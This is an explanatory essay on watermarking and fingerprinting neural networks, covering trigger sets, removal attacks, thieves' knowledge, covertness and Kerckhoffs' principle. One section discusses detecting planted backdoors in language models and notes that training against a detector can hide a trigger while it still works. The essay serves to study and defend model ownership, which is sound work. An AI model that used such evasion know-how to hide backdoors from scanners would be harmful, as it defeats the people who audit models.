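# What Model Watermarking Research Assumes About the Thief's Knowledge and Resources

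## How model watermarks work and how they are attacked

A model watermark is a hidden mark in a neural network that lets its owner recognise a stolen copy. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Copying the file of weights is cheap, but producing it can be expensive. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*). A watermark provides evidence in a dispute between the owner and the thief after the model has been copied, but it does not prevent the copying. The owner is the party that trained the model and embedded the mark. The thief, usually called the adversary or the attacker in papers, is a party that holds a copy without permission and wants to use it without the copy being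 recognised.

Owners lose control of models in several ways. In 2024 someone leaked a language model under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *SEW* (2026) deals with models that the owner published under a licence that a user then breaks. A thief may also copy a model without obtaining its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had run over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and had used the answers to improve their own models (Fortune, 2026). In July the US government accused one of the three, Moonshot AI, of copying an Anthropic model in this way (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026).

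Researchers do not use the terms "watermarking" and "fingerprinting" consistently. Liu and colleagues point out that one paper calls a secret query with a planted answer "fingerprinting" and another calls the same technique "watermarking". In work on language models, a fingerprint can be a secret query and its expected answer, whether the owner planted that answer or found that the model already gave it. It can also be another trait that lets an owner recognise a model, such as a pattern in its weights or in the text it produces.

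### A mark in the weights

The older of the two basic designs comes from *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), which used small image classifiers. Its scheme (the general method, as distinct from the secret used in one model) writes a string of bits into a single layer of the network.

The layer is a bank of filters, each a small block of weights that scans the image for a pattern. In the main example, it has 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each. The owner averages the filters position by position to get a list w of 576 numbers. The owner uses an average because it does not depend on the order of the filters, which anyone can shuffle without changing what the network computes if they rearrange the next layer to match.

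The key, the secret that the owner needs to check the mark, is a matrix X with one row for each bit and one column for each averaged weight. The owner fills it with random draws from a normal distribution. To read bit j, the owner multiplies row j by the list w, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

The owner embeds the mark by training the network so that these sums fall on the correct side of zero. Ordinary training minimises a measure of error on the task, E₀(w). The owner instead minimises E₀(w) + λR(w), where R(w) is a penalty that grows as the sums drift to the wrong side and λ sets its weight (0.01 in the experiments). The penalty has little effect on accuracy because a large network has many more weights than its task requires, so many settings of the weights do the task about equally well. With a 256-bit mark, the test error on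 CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. Forcing the same bits into a finished network, without regard to the task, raised the error to 10.57%.

Applying X to an unmarked network also yields bits, and about half of them will be right by luck. The owner therefore measures the watermark accuracy, the share of the mark that can still be read, and declares a model a copy only if it exceeds a decision threshold well over one half. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for spiking networks, a low-power kind of neural network. It stores 64 bits in the internal states of chosen neurons and requires at least 51 to match. If every bit were a fair coin toss, 51 or more would match about once in a million tries. In the paper's tests, none of 30,000 random keys passed.

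Checking either mark requires access to the suspect model's internals, called white-box access. A thief who keeps the model on a private server and sells only its answers does not provide that access.

### A mark in the behaviour

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, designed a watermark that can be detected with the queries a customer can make. They collected 100 abstract images and gave each one a random class label, so that a swirl of colour might be labelled "automobile". These labelled images form the trigger set, which serves as the watermark's key. During training, the owner adds two of them to every batch of ordinary pictures, and the network memorises them while learning its real task. The marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100 triggers. Unmarked networks did so for 7% of them on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes,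 and none on ImageNet, which has about a thousand. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without it.

Suppose an owner suspects an online service of running a copy of a ten-class model. The owner sends the 100 trigger images and counts how many answers match the assigned labels. A model that never saw the trigger set matches a random label one time in ten, so the owner should expect about 10 matches, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, measured the match rate by trying 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models. They fitted a normal curve to the results and set the threshold where an unmarked model would pass only 5% of the time, which came to 0.1504, or 16 matches in 100. By this threshold, a service that returns 12 matches would not be identified as a copy, but one that returns 72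 would.

The figure of 72 comes from experiments by Adi and colleagues. It is how many matches remained after they trained a marked model further on a different picture collection and then restored its original output layer. Yet their own formal rule is much stricter than 16 in 100, and would clear the same suspect. It allows only as many misses as the model's ordinary error rate, so a model that is 94% accurate would need roughly 94 matches. Choosing between the rules means trading false accusations against missed copies. A 5% threshold wrongly accuses one honest model in twenty, which is weak evidence for a court. Requiring 30 matches would cut the chance of a coincidence to about one in forty million, if the triggers behave independently, but would miss more altered copies. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) stresses that no design eliminates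 false detections entirely, so an owner has to estimate their probability and decide what is acceptable.

Newer trigger-set schemes keep the same structure. *ComMark* (2025) confirms ownership when the success rate on the triggers exceeds a preset threshold, and *DeepTracer* (2025) sets its threshold at 20% after comparing marked and clean models.

A high count alone does not prove who marked the model, or when. A dishonest claimant who has the weights can search for a key that happens to fit, and Riaño and colleagues found that a key made this way can pass their test. Their scheme and that of Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a commitment to the key beforehand. The commitment reveals nothing about the key, but the owner cannot change the key later.

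### Removal attacks

A removal attack alters or imitates a marked model to produce a useful surrogate model in which the owner no longer finds the mark. The definition requires usefulness because a thief could always erase a mark by setting every weight to zero. Lukas and colleagues count a surrogate as useful if it loses at most five percentage points of test accuracy, and they sort removal attacks into three families.

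Some attacks alter the weights: the thief trains the model further (fine-tuning), removes weights that contribute little (pruning) or stores the weights at lower precision. Honest users do the same things to adapt a model to a new task or fit it onto a phone. Uchida and colleagues list only fine-tuning and compression as expected attacks. Li and colleagues would call a watermark "robust" if it withstands ordinary modification and "secure" only if it also withstands deliberate attack, but most papers use "robust" for both.

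Other attacks alter the inputs and leave the weights alone. The thief blurs, compresses or adds noise to every query image before the model receives it, hoping to disrupt the triggers while keeping ordinary images recognisable. This can suppress a watermark that the owner detects from the model's answers, but it doesn't affect one written directly into the weights.

The third family is model extraction, in which the thief trains a new model on the marked model's answers. Most forms need only the access that any customer has. The thief does not copy the old weights, and the new model learns the trigger behaviour only to the extent that the answers show it, so the mark may fade even if the thief does not try to remove it.

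### Robust against which thieves

Lukas and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as robust if, after every removal attack, the message read from the surrogate matches the message read from the marked model to within a small tolerance. No scheme can strictly meet this definition because, as Adi and colleagues explain, a thief with unlimited computing power and unlimited correctly labelled examples can train an accurate, unmarked model from scratch.

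They therefore define the property as a game in which the thief has limited resources. The owner marks a model, and the thief receives it along with the public commitment and a source of correct labels. The thief also knows that the model is marked and how the scheme works. The thief wins by returning a model that is about as accurate but fails the ownership test. A scheme is unremovable if every thief with bounded running time has only a negligible chance of winning. They chose the time bound to fit the usual pattern of cryptographic proofs. The same paper mentions an alternative in which the thief has unlimited computing power but few labels, and a scheme that is unremovable under one definition might not be under the other.

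A watermark is robust if no thief in a given class can produce a useful surrogate without the mark, so a robustness claim is incomplete until it names the class. Many papers don't name it, and readers have to infer it from the attacks tested. Of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues examined in 2021, seven did not specify whether their robustness covered model extraction, three claimed to withstand any removal attack, and only the scheme of Adi and colleagues limited the thief's running time. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) observes that most trigger-set schemes still claim robustness with little theoretical guarantee.

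Two papers from 2026 show that researchers still vary widely in how precisely they state what a thief can do. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fingerprint for language models and assumes a thief who may apply "arbitrary post-processing", but its experiments cover only six kinds of change, including fine-tuning, merging with another model and rewording of the input. Riaño and colleagues make a narrower and more precise claim, about a thief who has the weights and understands the scheme but lacks the key. They explicitly exclude new models trained only on the marked model's normal outputs, so an owner can see that the mark is not meant to protect against extraction.

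Such a statement of what a thief wants, knows and can do is a threat model. For the part about knowledge, Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, offers a list that runs from weak to strong. The thief may know:

1. that the model carries a mark;
2. the model itself, with its weights;
3. which scheme the owner used;
4. some or all of the training data;
5. part or all of the mark or the trigger set.

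An adaptive attack uses the third item but not the key, while a watermark-agnostic attack needs no knowledge of which scheme the owner chose. A thief does not have to acquire the items in order. The thief in *SEW* holds the weights and knows that a mark exists, whereas a customer extracting a model may have read a published description of the scheme without ever seeing the weights. Riaño and colleagues add a secret that the list omits, the saved copy of the model from just before the marking, because a thief with both versions could compare them and search for the changes.

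A thief needs resources as well as knowledge, starting with data, because fine-tuning and extraction both require examples. Lukas and colleagues distinguish labelled data of the same kind as the model was trained on, unlabelled data of that kind, and transfer data from a different source. More data makes a thief more capable, but Boenisch notes that anyone with enough data to train a good model has less reason to steal one. The same is true of computing power, so Lukas and colleagues compare the running time of an attack with the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch. They call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of that time and slow if it takes more than three quarters. For a thief who relies on queries, the number of queries allowed and the detail of the answers also matter, because a list of confidence scores reveals more than a label alone.

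The remaining resource is other models. A thief might start from a freely available trained network instead of an untrained one, or steal models from several owners and take a vote among their outputs, so that no single owner's triggers determine the answer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) assumes a thief with full access to the weights and a public description of the scheme, but does not let the thief generate responses with a different language model of the same quality. Without that restriction, the thief could answer every query with the other model and would not need the stolen one.

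## Whether the thief knows the model is marked

The weakest kind of knowledge on Boenisch's list is knowing that the model is marked. Some thieves don't suspect a mark, while others suspect one because they know that owners use them. A thief may also learn of the mark from a licence or an announcement, and one who holds the weights may be able to test for it.

An attack such as fine-tuning has the same effect on a mark whether or not the thief knows the mark is there. But awareness influences whether the thief attacks the mark at all and how many resources the thief devotes to the attack. An assumption about awareness is therefore also an assumption about which attacks a scheme will face.

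### What papers assume

*Seeds Don't Lie* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) defines two thieves for RAW, a framework that recognises image classifiers copied through queries. The "naive attacker" extracts the model without knowing that it is marked. The "informed attacker" knows about the mark, but not which inputs the owner will check or which attacks the mark withstands, and tries to blur it after extracting the model, for example by pruning weights. Against both thieves, RAW distinguished copies from independently trained models with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing would give 0.5. The mark therefore withstood some extra processing, but the researchers chose the informed attacker's response, so the results don't establish how a real thief would respond to learning of the mark.

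Two 2026 schemes for image classifiers assume from the start that the thief knows the model is marked. In *SEW*, the thief holds the weights. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, assume a customer who knows that a mark exists but not its form, and who can send only a limited number of queries. They expect this customer to extract the model and then prune the copy, store it at lower precision or extract it again.

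Work on language models is less consistent. *CTCC* (2025) lists changes "aimed at disrupting the fingerprint signal", which implies a thief who at least suspects a fingerprint, but its threat model does not state what the thief knows. *SEAL* (2025) assumes a thief who understands both the watermarking mechanism and how the owner has deployed it, but a user who had never heard of watermarks might carry out any of the five kinds of attack it considers (two forms of fine-tuning, model extraction, lower-precision storage and merging with another model). *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* likewise finds that most robustness tests in the field cover only benign changes.

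### Marks that give themselves away

Boenisch lists secrecy among the requirements for a watermark: an unauthorised party should not be able to tell that it is present. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *RIGA*, call this property covertness and define it through a game. The owner trains one model without a mark, F₀, and one with a mark, F₁. A fair coin b, either 0 or 1, decides which of them the adversary A receives, and A has to say which it is. The mark is covert if no efficient adversary can make

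Pr[A(F_b) = b]

much larger than 1/2. Covertness and robustness are separate properties, since a mark can be easy to see and hard to remove, or well hidden and fragile. Wang and Kerschbaum consider covertness useful because it may discourage attempts at removal, but "not strictly necessary".

The scheme of Uchida and colleagues fails this game because its embedding penalty shifts the weights of the marked layer. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this shift changes the distribution of the weights enough to reveal the mark's presence and its length in bits. They then used the length to overwrite the mark. *DICTION* (2022) notes that the change is strongest in the marked layer, so a thief can also use it to locate the mark.

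A thief can test for a watermark without knowing in advance what trace the scheme leaves. In a property-inference test, the thief trains models with and without marks, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum ran this test under assumptions that favor the thief, who knows the training data, the exact architecture and the layer that holds the mark. The classifier detected 256-bit marks with over 95% accuracy, both for Uchida's scheme and for DeepSigns, a related scheme that disturbs the weights less.

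To hide the marks, they then trained a second network alongside the owner's model. The second network tries to distinguish the model's weights from those of 500 unmarked models, and the owner's model learns to fool it. With this training, detection accuracy rarely exceeded 60%. That result applies only to the detector they tried, but the definition of covertness covers every efficient detector, including ones nobody has designed yet.

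Trigger sets leave fainter traces. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to detect the abstract-image marks of Adi and colleagues. They trained ten marked and ten unmarked classifiers, fed each one 10,000 ordinary test images, and recorded the activity in the last convolutional layer, the last bank of filters before the network outputs a class. They grouped these records by image class and sampled from them repeatedly to get 2,000 training examples for a detector. Because a thief may not have the owner's data, they trained the detector on models for one set of images and tested it on models for another.

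The detector was right 74% of the time on average, ranging from 60% to 87% depending on the pair of image datasets. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the attack "fully distinguishes" marked networks from unmarked ones. The test also requires the thief to train twenty accurate models on a comparable task, which is feasible for small image classifiers but would be prohibitively expensive for large language models.

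### Detecting marks in language models

Language models can be tested with less computation because they can reproduce text they have memorised. *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages* (Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues, 2024) examined six models in which other researchers had planted a fingerprint. The fingerprint's designers considered it safe because nobody could guess the secret query. Hoscilowicz and colleagues searched for the planted answer instead, by starting the model from each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and looking for continuations it produced with unusual confidence. One pass took 1.5 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

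The planted answer surfaced in all six models. Two repeated it endlessly, which made it stand out, while the other four produced it with high probability but without the repetition. The first pass also turned up many harmless fragments from ordinary training, such as snippets of JavaScript, so a thief would have to judge which oddity was the mark. In the main example the answer was the Japanese word for hedgehog, which does not identify the owner. The researchers never recovered the secret query, and the method did not work through an ordinary chat window, so a thief needs control over the model's raw input. As a defence, they suggested that owners train the model so that the answer is improbable unless the secret query comes first.

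Most newer detection tools look for malicious backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Planted fingerprints and trigger sets work in the same way, so these tools could in principle find them too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It works partly because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to plant the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. More important for owners, Microsoft found that the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting.

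Backdoored models don't always leak this way, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free generations from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. Microsoft's scanner instead prompts the model with special formatting tokens, so this result weakens the premise that backdoored models leak but isn't a direct test of the scanner.

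*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a trigger by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of the public model it came from, without running the suspect model. It uses a few clean fine-tuned versions to learn what ordinary changes look like. On two small language models, the highest-ranked token in the whole vocabulary belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar penalized the detection statistic during training, the method recovered none of the triggers, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The owner of a watermarked model could hide a mark from a known test in the same way. The method also needs an unmarked ancestor for comparison, which a thief has if the owner fine-tuned a public model, but usually not if the owner trained the model from scratch.

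In theory, an owner can hide a mark from every efficient test, not just from one at a time. Khilar summarises cryptographic work on this, beginning with Goldwasser and colleagues, who constructed backdoors in simple two-layer networks that no efficient examiner of the weights can detect, provided certain mathematical problems are hard. Others extended such results to pretrained image models. These proofs assume that whoever plants the backdoor can set the weights directly, as an owner can. Most trigger-set marks and fingerprints are instead installed by training on examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors installed this way can be detected, because someone with a model's weights can reconstruct whatever it can learn from examples. Even a provably undetectable mark might not survive fine-tuning, since a thief can fine-tune a model without knowing whether it is marked.

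### Whether ignorance protects the owner

A thief who does not know of a mark will not deliberately attack it, so secrecy may protect a mark that would not withstand such an attack. This works only if an unaware thief does nothing else that damages the mark, a thief who suspects a mark leaves it alone, and the owner does not need to disclose it.

The assumption that unaware thieves will leave a mark intact is doubtful because ordinary use can damage marks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a central challenge to keep fingerprints in pretrained language models intact when users fine-tune the models for new tasks. Boenisch lists compression and continued training on new data as other routine steps that may erase a mark. Model extraction can also weaken a mark that the thief doesn't know about.

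A thief may also weaken a watermark through routine security work, without ever considering that the model is marked. Someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin has good reason to clean it of malicious backdoors. *BackFlush* (2026) found that a conventional method for making a model unlearn backdoors also weakens watermarks, and proposed a gentler method meant to preserve them.

A thief who does suspect a mark can clean the model as a precaution. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the thief puts the chance of a mark at 5% and the chance that the owner ever checks the model at 20%, and would lose $100,000 if caught. The expected loss from leaving the model alone is

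0.05 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $1,000,

so cleaning pays if it costs less than $1,000, counting any damage to the model. This assumes that the cleaning always works; if it worked half the time, the limit would be $500. The thief does not need to confirm the suspicion or identify the mark, because some removal attacks work without knowledge of the scheme.

The same calculation shows what better information is worth to the thief. In the table, the 20% and the $100,000 stay fixed, and each test is assumed to be equally accurate on marked and unmarked models. The 74% accuracy is the average from Shafieinejad and colleagues, and the 95% is from the unhidden marks in *RIGA*.

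| What the thief has to go on | Chance of a mark | Cleaning pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | 0% | $0 |
| Suspicion alone | 5% | $1,000 |
| Suspicion, and a 74% accurate test finds no mark | 1.8% | $360 |
| Suspicion, and a 74% accurate test finds a mark | 13% | $2,600 |
| Suspicion, and a 95% accurate test finds no mark | 0.28% | $55 |
| Suspicion, and a 95% accurate test finds a mark | 50% | $10,000 |
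| The owner's announcement | 100% | $20,000 |

Even after a positive result from the 95% test, the chance that the model is marked is only 50%, because unmarked models are so much more common in this example that false alarms are as frequent as correct detections. If cleaning cost $5,000, a positive result from the 95% test would change the thief's decision, but one from the 74% test would not. The amount at stake matters as much as what the thief knows. For a model whose misuse could cost the thief $10 million, suspicion alone would justify spending up to $100,000 on cleaning.

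Boenisch makes two remarks about knowing only that a mark exists, and they are hard to reconcile. She writes that this knowledge "will hardly serve as a warning" to release the stolen model with care, but also that a thief who knows of a mark can adapt the model's behaviour to avoid being identified. The first remark would hold if the thief could do nothing useful without further details, or if doing it cost too much. In the example, though, certainty that the model is marked raises the sum worth spending from $1,000 to $20,000, even though the thief learns nothing about the scheme. Awareness can also lead a thief to use the model privately, which requires no attack on the mark and, as Boenisch points out, is less likely to be discovered than selling access. Her second remark is therefore the safer basis for a threat model.

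Secrecy also has a drawback, because a mark can discourage theft only if potential thieves expect it. But announcing the mark gives every thief a reason to clean the model. Wang and Kerschbaum want covertness to deter removal, while an owner who wants to deter the theft itself has to give up some covertness. One compromise is to announce that some models are marked without saying which, so that the owner can partly control how strongly a thief suspects a mark. More frequent checks help deter theft but also raise the amount a thief should spend on cleaning. In the example, doubling the chance of a check to 40% doubles every limit in the table.

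Some owners cannot hide for long that their model is marked. The schemes of Adi and colleagues and of Riaño and colleagues have the owner publish a commitment, and if that commitment names the model, it also reveals that the model is marked. An owner who uses a mark to accuse someone in public reveals the mark's existence to everyone else who holds a copy.

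## Kerckhoffs' principle and what a model owner may keep secret

A thief who knows that a model carries a mark may not know how the mark works. Cryptographers have long held that a defender should not rely on that kind of ignorance. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the tables, code books and machines needed to use the system. The key, which the correspondents agree on and can change, stays secret. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else "should be considered public knowledge".

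Kerckhoffs argued that if many officers carry the apparatus, the enemy may capture it in any battle, even if every officer is loyal. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. But he was writing about a system that many commanders would use indefinitely. He thought many ingenious arrangements would be good enough for a brief exchange of letters between a few people.

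In 1949 Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* turned the principle into a mathematical assumption that the enemy knows every encryption the system can perform and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon acknowledged that real code-breakers often don't know the system, but he defended the assumption on two grounds. If the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher counts as part of the key. The assumption is also "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

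### From ciphers to watermarks

In *Steganography Security*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2018) credit Furon and colleagues with introducing the principle in 2002 to data hiding, the field that includes image and audio watermarking. The principle helps to explain the distinction between robustness and security, which Li and colleagues carried over from images to models. A robust mark only has to survive ordinary processing, while a secure one must also withstand an attacker who knows at least part of the method. Ke and colleagues quote Kalker's definition of security as the "inability by unauthorised users to have access to the raw watermarking channel", which roughly means that nobody without permission should be able to read, write or erase the hidden message.

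A mark can be robust to ordinary processing but not secure. Li and colleagues report that the 256-bit mark of Uchida and colleagues survived 20 further rounds of training, and the random deletion of 10% of the weights in the marked layer, with no bit errors. But writing a second 256-bit mark into the model with a different matrix corrupted a large share of the original bits. A thief who knows the scheme can do this without the owner's key.

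Keeping a method undocumented may offer little protection, as a public contest showed. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium formed to prevent music piracy, invited the public to attack four audio watermarks and two other security technologies. It supplied no documentation and gave participants no direct access to the software that embedded or detected the marks. Craver, Wu and colleagues (2001) still investigated how the technologies worked in *Reading Between the Lines*, and IT World Canada reported that their paper described how to disable the protection.

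SDMI then tried to stop publication. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, SDMI's lawyer wrote to the researchers in April 2001 that disclosing what they had learned could expose them to legal action under US copyright law. The letter leaked, and a website posted it along with the full paper. The threat delayed the researchers' formal presentation until a conference that August, but by then the findings were already public.

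### Where the scheme ends and the key begins

Applying the principle to models means deciding which of the owner's choices belong to the key. Ke and colleagues would exclude procedural settings, such as the size of the image blocks a method uses, even if nobody can read the message without them. A key should come from a random number generator and have too many possible values for anyone to search.

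Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, apply a similarly strict test to marks in chip layouts. They reason that anyone with the source code can repeat every step that does not use the key. In their scheme, a random 32-byte key therefore determines which parts of the layout carry the mark and what the mark should look like. They criticise earlier schemes for relying on the secrecy of selected regions, parameters and intermediate designs.

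By this test, trigger inputs usually belong to the key, but the secret in a large trigger set may be small. Adi and colleagues used 100 different abstract images with random labels. In Content, another scheme that Lukas and colleagues examined, every trigger is a picture from one class with the same patch added, such as a white square, and all the triggers share one label. A thief who learned the patch and the class could make new triggers, however many images the owner had kept hidden. In DAWN, the owner deliberately gives wrong answers to a small share of a customer's queries. A thief who extracts the model already has the trigger images, since they are the thief's own queries, and lacks only the knowledge of which answers were wrong.

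The method for generating triggers is part of the scheme. Frontier Stitching, for example, uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The owner generates them by applying a published technique to the model. A thief who has the weights can use the same technique on other images to get triggers of the same kind, though not the owner's exact triggers.

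The marked layer is harder to classify, because whether it is a setting or part of the key depends on the scheme. Li and colleagues note that a thief who knows the exact layer can mount stronger attacks, so an owner has reason to hide it. But a network with 50 layers offers only 50 choices, or less than 6 random bits, and a thief might be able to attack all of them, so the layer is still a setting. In the scheme of Riaño and colleagues, location is part of the key, which specifies a layer, a neuron and a time step for each bit of the mark, all drawn at random, along with a secret input and the bits themselves. The key must contain at least 128 bits of randomness.

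Li and colleagues describe the projection matrix in Uchida's scheme as "somewhat playing the role of a watermarking key", and their caution is justified. The matrix holds 256 × 576 = 147,456 random numbers in the main example, far too many to guess, but Lukas and colleagues designed an attack on the scheme that uses the public rule for reading the bits and does not need the matrix.

A model owner should treat as public any training settings, such as the weight λ on the embedding penalty or the length of the message. Only a limited range of values works well, and a thief can find typical ones in the papers.

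Hiding the decision threshold gains the owner little, because a thief without the key cannot measure a surrogate model's watermark accuracy. Publishing the threshold before the test prevents the owner from choosing one after seeing the result, which could make almost any model fail. Riaño and colleagues fix their rule in advance, but Lukas and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting a threshold.

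Researchers make different assumptions about what the owner can keep secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines two types of thief, and only the adaptive one knows which watermarking scheme the owner used.

| Study | What the thief knows about the mark | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, non-adaptive thief | That the model is marked | The scheme and the trigger set |
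| Lee and colleagues, adaptive thief | How the scheme generates triggers | The source images and the trigger set |
| Lukas and colleagues | The scheme | The key and the owner's settings |
| Riaño and colleagues | The whole method | The key and the copy from before marking |
| Kahng and Liu (chip layouts) | The method, source code, tools and intermediate files | The 32-byte key and keys derived from it |

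"The thief knows the scheme" therefore has no fixed meaning. Lukas and colleagues hide the owner's settings from the thief, but they treat the choice of settings as a game in which both sides know how every version of an attack performs against every version of the mark. The thief does not see the owner's choice but knows all the options and can prepare for the best one. Lee and colleagues do not give their adaptive thief these results. A mark that withstood one of these thieves might fail against the other, even though both papers could describe the attack as adaptive.

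### Whether to assume that the scheme is public

One argument for the principle is that methods leak. Cedarville University's *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways an enemy can obtain a cryptosystem. Capture is less of a danger for model owners than for armies, because an army has to send its code books into the field, while an owner can release a model and keep the program that marked it. SDMI was in a weaker position because it wanted protection for devices its members did not control. Reverse engineering is still possible, because the thief has the marked model, and its weights can reveal traces of the mark.

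Staff also change jobs, and everyone who worked on the marking software knows the scheme, while an owner can restrict the key to two or three people. Ke and colleagues add that keeping an algorithm secret is expensive, since the secrecy covers software, hardware and operators, and a leak may force the organisation to replace all of them. Replacing a key is much cheaper. This advantage is somewhat smaller for watermarks, because a new key protects only models released after the change. A former employee who remembers the old key can still help a thief who holds an older model.

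Another premise is that most schemes are already public. Lukas and colleagues released code for all eleven schemes they tested and for the attacks. An owner who uses one of these schemes can hide which one it is, but not how it works.

The obvious reply is that an owner can choose secretly among many schemes. Shannon's first answer shows how to measure what this adds. If a thief considers all eleven schemes equally likely, the choice is worth

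log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits,

and even a thousand equally likely variants would add only about 10 bits. These figures are tiny beside a 128-bit key, but they understate the trouble for the thief. A code-breaker who tries the right key sees readable text. A thief who has tried to remove a mark gets no such confirmation, and each further attempt costs computing time and may make the model less accurate. The owner's advantage disappears, however, if one attack works against every scheme on the list. Lukas and colleagues found combinations of attacks that removed all the marks they surveyed, so a secret choice among those eleven would have offered little protection.

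An owner could instead invent a scheme and never publish it. The thief would then have no list to work through, but the owner would have no outside check on the scheme. Ke and colleagues argue that nobody can establish a method's security by open analysis while its details remain confidential. A weak private scheme looks the same as a strong one in ordinary use, and the owner may discover the weakness only when the test fails to identify a stolen model.

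The remaining premise is that owners use the same scheme to mark many models. If the scheme's security depends on keeping the method secret, a leak exposes every model marked with it. Using a public scheme with an independent random key for each model limits the damage from a leaked key to one model.

One could reply that the owner can replace a one-off secret by devising a new trick for each release. Kerckhoffs' exception for brief exchanges between a few people seems to allow this. Officers of his day made a similar argument, saying that battlefield orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours and that the army can always change its key. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for much longer, and that an army should not count on being able to change keys during a long campaign.

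A model owner is in a worse position than that army because nobody can change the mark in a copy that a thief already holds. But models become outdated quickly, so a secret that lasted a year might cover most of a model's commercial life. The reply is therefore reasonable for a single short-lived model with a small team, but much weaker for a company that marks every release the same way.

A public scheme also has a cost, because anyone can use the published reading rule to look for false claims. Wang and Kerschbaum therefore require that no key should yield a predictable message from every model. For any key k, with the weights w and the message m chosen at random from a set M of possible messages,

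Pr[Extract(w, k) = m] ≈ 1/|M|,

where Extract is the reading rule. With 256-bit messages the chance is one in 2²⁵⁶. This rules out a master key that would claim every model. It does not rule out a key fitted to one particular model after its release, which is why owners need the dated commitments described earlier.

On balance, an owner has good reason to keep the scheme secret but poor reason to rely on its secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the owner may leave the method unpublished but must judge the mark as if the thief had read about it. A robustness claim that holds only while the method stays secret needs an estimate of how long that will be, which can't be calculated the way the number of possible keys can.

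### Why a watermark key protects less than a cipher key

Shannon left concealment, such as invisible ink, out of his theory and called it "primarily a psychological problem". A watermark is partly a form of concealment, so his results do not automatically apply to it. Cedarville University's textbook describes steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material, as a direct violation of Kerckhoffs' principle. Ke and colleagues disagree, arguing that a key can determine whether anyone detects the message, but they concede that few methods of their time withstood an analyst who knew the algorithm.

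A long random key protects an encrypted message because the enemy has to find that exact key, and 128 random bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. But a thief can remove a watermark without finding the key. In the scheme of Riaño and colleagues, a model passes the test with at least 51 correct bits out of 64, so corrupting any 14 makes it fail. Suppose a thief who did not know where any bit was stored used an attack that flipped each bit with a probability of one quarter. On average 48 bits would still be correct, and the model would fail the test about three times in four, however long the key was.

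Such blind damage may also ruin the model, which gives the owner some protection. Riaño and colleagues removed 90% of the weights and found that all 20 of their marks stayed above the threshold, so blunt changes did not easily corrupt that many bits.

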